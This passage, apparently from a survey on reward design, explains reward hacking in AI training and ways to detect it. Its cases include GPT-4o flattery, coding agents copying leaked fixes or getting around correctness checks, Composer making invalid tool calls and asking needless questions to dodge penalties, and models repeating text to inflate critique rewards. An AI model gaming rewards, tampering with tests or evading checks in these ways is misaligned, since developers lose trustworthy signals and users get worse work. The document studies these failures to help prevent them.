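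In one model, OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a switch by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of training. After developers added instruction-style text, the figure rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps. Across 29 of the histories, training between the base and released models raised the figure in some and lowered it in others, with a median change of about 11 points. These results cover only one kind of sycophancy, and none of the models was GPT-4o. But they fit OpenAI's explanation that the primary reward was restraining an existing tendency at least as well as the simpler explanation that the thumbs signal created the tendency.

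### The goblin habit

OpenAI's second post-mortem, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes how the company's models began filling their answers with metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. This fault was much less serious than the first, but the post-mortem offers better evidence about the cause.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. While staff were checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked them to check it too. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. The numbers rose much further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

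This time it found that goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt could explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the rollouts that contained either word.

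This comparison shows that the reward was higher when the words were present, but not that the words themselves raised it. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. A stricter test would be to score an answer, replace the goblin with something duller, and score it again. Either way, rewarding playful answers that often contain goblins makes goblins more common in training. The post also doesn't explain why this reward favoured creatures, and OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

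The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to responses without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Nerdy still accounted for most of the mentions because equal proportional growth can leave a large difference in absolute numbers.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and goblins become more common in rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts as examples for the model to imitate in a later stage of training, which strengthens the habit. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These examples could have reinforced the habit, but OpenAI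 doesn't report how much of the spread came from them and how much from the original reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the spread in small open models. They trained the models under one system prompt, on answers that always included the word "Goblin", and then tried other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When they trained with the Playful Mentor prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between it and the others. In general, habits spread further when the training prompt made the model behave much as it did by default.

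Nerdy sounds much more like Playful Mentor than like the generic assistant, so these results would predict a habit that stayed mostly within Nerdy. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT fit that prediction. GPT-5.5 fits it less well, because it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Recycled training examples could explain the difference. However, the comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples alone, with no reward.

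OpenAI made four repairs.

| Repair | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removed the reward signal that favoured creatures | None yet |
| Filtered examples with creature words out of the training data | None yet |
| Told GPT-5.5 in Codex, through its standing instructions, to avoid creatures | No figures |

The second and third repairs address the cause, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested that model in Codex, and the instruction was a stopgap, like the prompt change for GPT-4o. A word filter is also limited, since it removes goblins from the examples but leaves other mannerisms that the same reward may have encouraged.

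Zhao and colleagues tried a different fix. They trained the goblin habit under one prompt while penalising the model for changing how it answered with no system prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and the habit stayed strong under the training prompt, at 61.0%. This could help a company that wants to confine a personality to its own prompt, though it would not have stopped the Nerdy reward from favouring goblins.

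*The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), an essay on the case, points out that people noticed this fault only because it appeared as a single word that anyone could search for. A reward could just as easily change how confident a model sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question, and no simple search would find that. The essay concludes that such leaks are probably much more common than the reported cases. That is a guess, but GPT-4o's flattery supports it, because the flattery wasn't tied to any single word and passed every formal test.

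### A reward for good criticism

Some teams now use generative reward models, which are language models that read two answers, write a critique of them and then choose the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba trained one, and an appendix records the hacks the team encountered during training.

Such models usually earn a reward when their verdict matches a person's. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model can often be right for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues compared several models' critiques with people's and found that a flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a smaller specialised model's. They therefore added a bonus for critiques that made the same points as a person's.

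At first, the reward was based on recall, the share of a person's points that also appeared in the model's critique. The model learned to write an enormous number of criticisms, so that some were bound to match. This raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results.

The team switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's. Suppose a person makes two points, and the model makes 20 that include both. Recall is 100%, but precision is 10%, so the F1 score is only 18%.

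Recall had looked like the better choice before training. Of the measures the team tried on 49 hand-labelled critiques, a version of recall was the most accurate, with 46 correct, and the best version of F1 had 45. The difference is too small to mean much, and the test could not have revealed recall's weakness because nobody had written those critiques to exploit it.

Most of the training data had no human critiques to compare with. Giving the bonus only where critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus. The team attributes this to conflicting rewards. They trained a second model to predict the bonus for the remaining examples, and kept updating it during training because a fixed version became less accurate as the critiques changed.

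With these changes in place, longer training runs produced another hack. The critiques became extremely long, the bonus rose implausibly, and the verdicts got worse. The model was repeating the same criticism, presumably because each copy of a matching point counted as another match. The team told the language model that compares critiques to check for repetition first. The finished 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.8% across the team's benchmarks, against 61.6% for a version trained without the bonus, but the team does not report a separate test of the repetition check.

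## What has gone wrong when the reward is a test or a record of use?

A reward model can misjudge what people want, and people can approve of wrong answers. Computing the reward with a program seems to avoid both problems. A unit test gives the same result however friendly or confident an answer sounds, and developers can run it on millions of attempts without asking people to judge them. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied infrastructure for training the coding model Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the more verifiable a reward is, the more computing power developers can put into training on it.

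A test checks only what its writer thought of checking, and usually only the result, not how the system reached it. A system can pass by giving a wrong answer that the test accepts, by finding the right answer instead of working it out, or by interfering with the test. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,968 tasks for agents that work in a computer's terminal. Leading models could hack 323 of them (16%) given only the task description.

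Training on faulty tests makes this behaviour more common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment with an exploitable test, then gave them separate programming exercises. In one model, the share of solutions that looked like exploits rose from 3% to 17% during reinforcement learning. In another it rose from 4% to 41%, though part of that increase may have come from an earlier stage in which the model imitated examples.

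### Incomplete checks

In *How to Train Your Agent*, a talk about work at the start-up OpenPipe, Corbitt (2025) describes an engineer who was training a language model to play Connections. In this New York Times puzzle, players sort 16 words into four groups of four. There are about 2.6 million ways to do this, so guessing hardly ever works. The score stayed low until about step 40 of training, then shot up, and the engineer announced that the problem was solved.

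The team read the answers and found that the model was putting all 16 words in every group. The checker did not verify that each group had only four words, so this answer got a perfect score on every puzzle. Corbitt doesn't describe the repair, but counting the words in each group would close the loophole. Someone had to read the answers to find the fault, because a jump in the score can also come from real improvement. OpenPipe's email-searching agent also improved sharply early on, when it was probably learning to use its tools.

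In a more public case, Sakana AI announced a system in February 2025 that wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. The system prompted existing language models to write new programs, tested them, and built on the successful ones, without training a model. Selecting programs by score has much the same weakness as training a model on the score, because a program that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test is still selected.

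A Twitter user examined some of the published programs and found that they were bogus, according to *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025). Sakana then issued a correction saying that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Sakana made the evaluation code more robust.

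That did not fix the tasks themselves, which came from the public benchmark KernelBench. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of these tasks for a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some tasks had correct outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could be larger than the outputs. If a test tolerates errors larger than the correct output, a program that only returns zeros will pass.

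Sakana's researchers built a new benchmark that tests each program with several input sizes and starting values. They also used language models to screen out incorrect programs before running them. These screeners were right 73–82% of the time on small sets of examples, accurate enough to save computing time but not to replace the tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* revised the original tasks and added guidance on judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

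One such check compares the result with what the hardware can physically do. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) estimated the shortest possible running time for each task and rejected any program that beat it by more than 10%. The study also found that an exploit used in one attempt tended to carry over into the agent's later attempts, so missing one can spoil many later results.

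### Training tasks that contain their own answers

Developers often build tasks for coding agents from real software projects. They restore a project to its state before someone fixed a bug, describe the bug to the model, and reward the model if hidden tests pass. The original fix is usually public, so a model can also earn the reward by finding and copying it.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how this problem came back as a model improved. The developers had removed each project's later history and its links to online copies, but later in training the model began to restore the links or download the history by other means. The model needed the network to install packages and read documentation, so instead of cutting it off completely, the developers blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, and told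 the model that the action was prohibited. They then inspected attempts by hand and concluded that the hacking had effectively stopped. The inspection is reasonable evidence about the tricks they knew of, but a filter based on particular words may miss others.

Xiaomi's developers went further, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). They isolated the tasks from the network and deleted later history, leftover build files and caches that might contain the solution. They then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining exploits, and it found many that they had not seen in training and that their cleanup had missed. The developers repeatedly repaired the tasks and reran the agent until it found no successful exploit in any task.

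They also looked for faulty tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent judged every solution against the task description. The tests were probably incomplete if they passed a solution the auditor judged wrong, and probably too strict if they failed one it judged right.

During training, a grader looked for solutions that depended on a leaked answer and set their reward to zero. The share of attempts with confirmed hacking stayed below 2%. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been several hundred hacks per step, not counting any the grader missed.

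Setting the reward for copied answers to zero discourages copying least on the hardest tasks, where the incentive to copy is strongest. Xiaomi trained with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, and used groups of 16. If one attempt copies the answer and eight honest attempts pass, the average reward is 0.5, so the copied attempt's zero is below average and training makes copying less likely. If all the honest attempts fail, every attempt has a reward of zero and training does nothing to discourage the copying.

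*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents, later described finding leaked reference solutions in Xiaomi's public MiMo coding environment. If Xiaomi's hack agent had already cleared these tasks, its failure to find an exploit was weak evidence that none existed. The Avalon developers had also checked their own environments before training, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 sets of environment code during the run. Other public tasks they used could not teach anything useful, because one collection included problems with no description and another lacked the checking programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

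*Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar leaks, including extra copies of the target code that the model could use. Its developers removed the copies and restored the original test files before scoring, so the model could not raise its score by changing the tests.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had this trouble with tasks it had created. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) says that the company trained this version of its coding model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous one. In some of these tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it. The program's existing tests provided the reward.

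As Composer improved, it found traces of what the agent had deleted. In one task it recovered part of a missing function's definition from a leftover cache file. In another it worked out the interface of an outside library from compiled code. Cursor found both shortcuts with monitoring agents, but does not say how it repaired the tasks or whether it withheld the reward. A programmer might reasonably use compiled code this way at work, but it was a hack here because Cursor wanted the model to practise writing the feature, and the test could not show how the model had got its information.

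Models may still look for leaked answers after the leaks have been closed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks from three large software projects, with the later history removed and the network blocked. Nearly every model, including MiMo-V2.6-Flash, still searched for the answer at least once, and the searches were concentrated on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was probably ordinary engineering.

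Gui believes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That fits the developers' reports, but Gui tested only finished models. Comparing versions from before and after training on leaky tasks would test this explanation better. The result for Claude shows that a strong coding model need not have the habit.

### Habits that tests ignore

A model can also solve the task without cheating and still develop habits that its users dislike. Xiaomi's audits found that models trained only to pass tests increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed safety checks or added features in case a test checked for them. Xiaomi responded with a grader that compared all the attempts at a task and gave more of the credit to the better solutions among those that passed. Models trained with it tended to make smaller changes that were easier to maintain.

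Cursor added separate rewards for such habits. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for using the product's tools badly. For example, Composer loses reward if it creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished.

Cursor's researchers also watched for new behaviors during training and occasionally added a reward to correct one. For example, Composer began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at other times it stopped using every tool except the terminal.

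The report does not explain either habit. The terminal can do most of what the other tools do, so a test of the finished code would not favor using them. Composer 2 also had a length penalty that could weight different kinds of text differently, so reasoning may have moved into comments because it was penalized less there. If so, one reward term would have caused the habit that another had to correct. Cursor doesn't give the weights of the added rewards or say how well they worked.

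For Composer 2.5, Cursor tried a more precise correction. A model may make hundreds of tool calls in one attempt, so a single bad call barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measured how it changed the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trained the model to match those probabilities without the hint. This changes one decision without adding a term to the reward for the whole attempt.

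### Training on real use

Cursor also trains Composer on how people use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. The company therefore releases a version of the model, records how users respond, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. It runs its own tests on the new version before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In March 2026, Cursor described two faults that this process had produced.

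The first involved tool calls, which are the model's requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

Composer probably learned this from the examples that remained in training, since the discarded ones never entered it and could not have taught the behavior directly. Suppose that on a difficult task, the model makes a valid call 95% of the time and an invalid one 5%. Most of the valid attempts fail, so training makes valid calls less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so invalid calls can become more likely without ever being rewarded. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

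The second fault came from a reward that depended partly on Composer's edits. A bad edit could lower the reward but asking the user a question could not, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1, and a question earns 0. The model then scores higher on average by asking whenever its chance of making a good edit is below 50%. The Gran Turismo agent that pulled over to let other cars pass had a similar incentive.

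Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, so it could not penalise every question heavily. But the reward never made asking further questions a bad choice, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left the reward alone. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but does not say what it changed. A small penalty for each question might have worked, as might rewarding the finished task instead of the individual edit.

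### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit any fault in how the company collects and processes data. But they argue that a hack is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report.

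Cursor's own cases only partly support this. An invalid tool call is useless to a programmer, but Cursor discarded examples containing one before any complaint could affect the reward. Users' objections helped only after Cursor repaired the system that recorded them. Cursor found the fall in editing through monitoring, not complaints.

Even an accurate record of what users do can mislead. Cursor measured whether Composer's edits stayed in the user's code and whether users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages. In a live comparison, it found that real-time training improved the first measure by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. If the first measure is the share of edits that stayed, avoiding difficult edits would also improve it. The table gives an invented example with 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones.

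| | Model edits every time | Model asks a question on risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edits kept on easy requests | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Edits kept on risky requests | 8 of 20 | None attempted |
| Share of edits kept | 80% | 90% |
| Total edits kept | 80 | 72 |

A larger share of the second model's edits is kept, but it completes less work, at least until users answer its questions. A company that tracked only this share could mistake the hack for progress. Cursor does not say how it calculates the measure, and nothing suggests that this effect explains the improvement it reported.

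Live users have one advantage over a fixed reward model, as another case from Corbitt's talk shows. Corbitt trained a model to write headlines for Hacker News, a technology discussion site, using a reward model that predicted how many votes each headline would get. The headlines improved for about 1,000 steps. At around step 1,200 the score jumped, and Corbitt found the model was giving every article the same headline, "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

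Readers would soon have stopped voting for a headline that appeared on every story, but the reward model scored each copy as if it were new. Corbitt fixed the problem by having a second language model check whether the article supported the headline, and reports that this worked well. The check might have been needed even with votes from real readers, since Corbitt conceded that the false headline would probably have got plenty of votes, at least once.

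Users help much less when they like the fault. Many people gave a thumbs-up to GPT-4o's flattery, and their approval counted as a success in the live comparison before its release. A model could also learn to avoid a language whose speakers rate the same answers more harshly, because doing so would raise its average rating. Ciklopea's *Lost in Translation*, a language company's blog post, repeats a popular but unconfirmed story that a GPT model stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users gave it so many negative ratings.

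Programmers probably distort the signal less than people chatting with an assistant, because they are unlikely to approve of code that does not run. However, Cursor says it usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. Code that hides an error may look fine for much longer, and in the meantime it counts as an edit the user kept. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks and users judge the complete result. That should expose more of the edits that fail later, provided users test the result before judging it.

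## Which checks reveal a faulty reward?

Cursor found both of its reward faults by monitoring a model that people were already using. Designers can find some faults much earlier, and a few by arithmetic alone. The earliest checks also take the least work, but they catch only the faults a designer thinks to look for.

### Calculating returns on paper

Knox and colleagues drew up eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

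| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of an outcome |
| Order of preference | A trip that everyone would call worse has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts a higher chance of a crash than people would |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents repeat a bad behaviour that raises their return |
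| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair cost |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until one algorithm did well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the discount factor, the time step or the conditions for ending an episode |

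Only the check for loopholes needs a trained agent. To check the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The table shows this comparison for the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, assuming a 1 km trip at 60 km/h.

| Reward term | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
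| 1 per metre of progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 per km/h of speed gained | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 for leaving the lane completely | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.00002 for total collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car is a hundred-thousandth of the penalty for leaving the lane. Arriving safely still scores best, so the reward doesn't encourage an agent that can drive well to crash. The fault matters for an agent that can't drive well, because it scores far higher by setting off and crashing than by staying put. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could evaluate also scored crashing above staying put, although one of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.

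The other two rewards preferred the parked car but failed the check on risk. One was for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Waiting until time runs out at 20 seconds earns −1, crossing in 4 seconds earns 0.8, and crashing halfway earns −10.1. If p is the chance of a safe crossing at which trying and waiting are worth the same, then

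−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p),

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes in nearly one attempt in six. On a crossing of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards accepted about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

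The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 18,000 instead of 10 to favour crossing only when the car crashes in fewer than one crossing in 10,000. A penalty that large could teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty from a small value to its true value as the driving improves. Knox also warns in the lecture that if the training software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 counts no more than a reward of 1 for arriving.

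These calculations take hours and are good at exposing badly chosen weights. However, they depend on assumptions about speeds and distances, and Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which nearly all the papers they reviewed used in training. A calculation from the published formula also cannot catch an error in the code or a behaviour that nobody thought to compare, such as circling in a lagoon. Knox and colleagues showed that published rewards fail the checks, but they did not test whether rewards that pass produce better drivers.

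### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends the same idea from one pair of trips to a whole list. A trajectory is the record of one episode. A person ranks several trajectories, the designer ranks them by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. In their 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues define it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

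where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 to 1, like the Kendall's tau on which it is based. The list can also include gambles, as in their driving example.

| Outcome | Person's rank | Return | Reward's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
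| Arrive safely | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Stay parked | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 90% chance of arriving, 10% chance of crashing | 3 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 2 |
| Crash | 4 | −50 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on whether to stay parked or take the gamble, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Lowering the return for a crash to −100 makes the gamble worth −1 and raises the coefficient to 1. But that coefficient covers only the four outcomes on the list. A gamble with a 5% chance of crashing would be worth 4.5, and most people would still rather stay parked.

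The coefficient does not change if the designer rescales the reward or adds potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation or mix of situations. The designer can therefore add such shaping without checking the reward again.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld where about half of Booth and colleagues' participants had submitted invalid rewards. Participants saw two rewards at a time and had to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. They took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was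 not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include making the ranking.

The study tested the coefficient under favorable conditions, because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the same task metric they used to judge the trained agents. Participants who picked the reward with the higher coefficient therefore had nearly ideal guidance. A real expert may be inconsistent or overlook something. In the later Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, a person compared the recordings. Agents trained on the benchmark's own reward landed on the pad every time, much more often than agents trained on rewards that participants had tuned with the coefficient.

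The main difficulty is getting varied trajectories and someone to rank them. In the gridworld, 12 trajectories gave much the same scores as 1,200, but the researchers had produced them by partly training agents on different rewards. The coefficient cannot reveal a loophole that none of the trajectories exploits.

### Logging each reward term

Once training starts, designers can record each reward term separately instead of only the total. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist for users of its software, recommends this because one term may be easier to increase than the others, and an agent may learn to increase only that one. Recording the terms separately adds almost no overhead, and it would have shown immediately that Ant's contact penalty was stuck at zero.

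A reward term can have the largest total in the log without affecting behaviour, for example if it gives 5 points whatever the agent does. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured each term's effect on actions directly. Many algorithms train a network to predict the return that will follow each action. The researchers had the network predict each term's share of that return separately, so that the weighted shares add up to the usual prediction. They then left one term out of the sum and measured how much this changed the direction in which training would adjust the agent's action. They call this change the term's influence.

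In one case, a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course earned reward for moving forward and lost it for falling. Early in training, the fall penalty had the most influence and the agent predicted almost no reward for moving forward, so it stood still. The researchers cut the penalty's initial weight to 0.01, then raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the walkers moved forward sooner and learned faster, which supports Knox and colleagues' suggestion of phasing in a collision penalty.

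In Lunar Lander, the separate predictions revealed a fault in the agent's observations, not in the reward. The predictions matched the rewards the agent later received, except for the landing reward near the end of an episode. The simulator gives that reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent could not tell how long it had been waiting. Adding a timer to its observations improved the predictions. A designer who saw only the total return might have changed the landing reward instead.

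These were demonstrations on benchmarks that the algorithm could already solve. The predictions also describe only the current policy, so a designer cannot use them to foresee what the agent will do after retraining with new weights. The method needs a network that predicts returns from actions. GRPO does not use one, so many language-model developers can log the reward terms but cannot measure their influence. Logging the terms also cannot reveal harm that none of them measures.

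### Ordinary bugs that look like reward faults

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes how Rahtz found an error that had stopped training for a couple of months. Giving the system the difference between successive video frames helped far more than it should have in such a simple task. Subtracting frames sets an unchanging background to zero, so the improvement suggested that something was wrong with the scale of the images. Rahtz had forgotten to rescale them when training the reward model. Rahtz took a long time to think of looking closely at the rewards that model predicted.

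Rahtz advises logging every measurement that might help and investigating anything odd. The randomness of the policy's choices was a much more sensitive sign of progress than the reward per episode. Rahtz ignored a slight drop in frames processed per second, and the bug causing it went unnoticed for months.

A limit in the training setup can also look like a fault in the reward or the model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training language models on a few processors, describes an agent that answered questions by searching for information. The agent kept failing on questions that needed two or three searches because it ran out of turns, but the developers blamed the model. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points.

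PyTorch recommends testing an algorithm first on small problems where the best possible return is known. If it falls well short there, the designer should look for a bug before changing the reward. Rahtz suggests also trying an established algorithm on the new task. Both tests take little time compared with months of confusion, but neither would catch a mistake in the reward code, for which scoring a few episodes by hand is better.

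### Tracking a second measure

A rising reward is weak evidence that the reward function is sound, because training is meant to raise the reward even when the function is flawed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They also scored each agent on the true reward, which they had not used in training. In five of the nine cases, agents with larger networks scored lower on the true reward.

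In one of the five, the agent controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of traffic, but the real aim was to shorten journeys. Agents with small networks merged, while those with larger networks stopped on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, so a chart of the reward would have suggested success, but the average journey took longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

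If a second measure of the same goal falls while the reward rises, something is wrong, because progress towards the goal should raise both. Verma's search agent, for example, was rewarded for accurate answers and for four good habits, such as using the text it had found and not repeating searches. By step 1,000 of training, its reward had risen to about 0.50, but its exact-match accuracy on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Logs of the habits would have been reassuring, since the agent scored about 88% for using its sources and made only about one search per question.

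At step 1,302, the answers grew long enough to hit the length limit, and training collapsed. The developers suspected the limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the fault was rewarding good habits even when the answer was wrong. The second collapse makes the limit an unlikely cause, but it does not by itself prove Verma's explanation.

Accuracy on separate questions can also fall because a model has memorised its training questions. To distinguish this from a faulty reward, a designer can score the model's answers to the separate questions with the training reward as well. If that score rises while accuracy falls, the reward is at fault. If both fall, the model has probably overfitted.

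The second measure has to be independent of the reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning, with a diagnostic score meant to detect when the model was exploiting surface features of good answers. However, the diagnostic relied on some of the same features as the reward. Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, but afterwards nearly every answer scored close to 0.99 and nearly all were wrong, so the score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's live test of GPT-4o, which counted thumbs-up ratings, had a similar weakness.

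For a hand-written reward, Knox recommends keeping the shaping terms separate and plotting the return with and without them. For language models, developers usually chart the reward and the model's distance from the original model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both can look normal while quality falls, and says developers often skip a separate evaluation or run one only at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends regularly comparing the model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, on prompts kept out of training. If the reward rises but the model's win rate in these comparisons doesn't, the guide advises going back to the last version that was still improving.

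Reliable answers and human ratings are expensive, but even a small number can help a lot. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model with a reward based on an evaluator's replies to questions about the model's solutions. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get the evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. However, developers who use known answers in the reward need a separate set to check it.

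### Watching what the system does

Two systems can have the same accuracy but work in different ways. Verma describes two equally accurate versions of the search agent, one that looked up its answers and one that ignored the search tool and answered from memory. The second would probably do worse on unfamiliar questions, but its accuracy didn't show that.

PyTorch's checklist recommends that designers watch their agents, since learning curves can hide a bug or an exploit. Watching is how people usually catch faults they did not think to measure. It takes time, and a small sample misses rare behaviour. If a fault appears in 1% of rollouts, someone who reads 20 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance.

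Reading the highest-reward rollouts is more efficient when the fault raises the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests reading the top 20 and looking for shared features, such as the same flattering opening. This would not have caught Composer's invalid tool calls, because Cursor discarded them before scoring.

### Testing the finished system

A reward can pass all these checks in one setting and fail in another, as Booth and colleagues' participants found when food and water were far apart. For the later study, Muslimani and colleagues also trained agents to drive in Gran Turismo 7 and tested them on all of the game's 552 cars, though on only one track. They used several measures because no single one describes a driving style. Finishing position alone would not have shown the change in agents trained to be aggressive, which left the track and hit other cars more often than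 agents trained on the default reward but did not finish significantly higher.

Developers also need to test a reward on models as strong as the one they will eventually train. In four of Pan and colleagues' five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. A designer who tests a reward only on a small model may see nothing wrong, or even a trend that would predict the drop.

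Experts can notice problems that no test covers, as Polyphony Digital's drivers did with GT Sophy's poor sportsmanship. But expert time is expensive, and developers can easily overrule an impression, as OpenAI did when some of its testers said GPT-4o felt slightly off.

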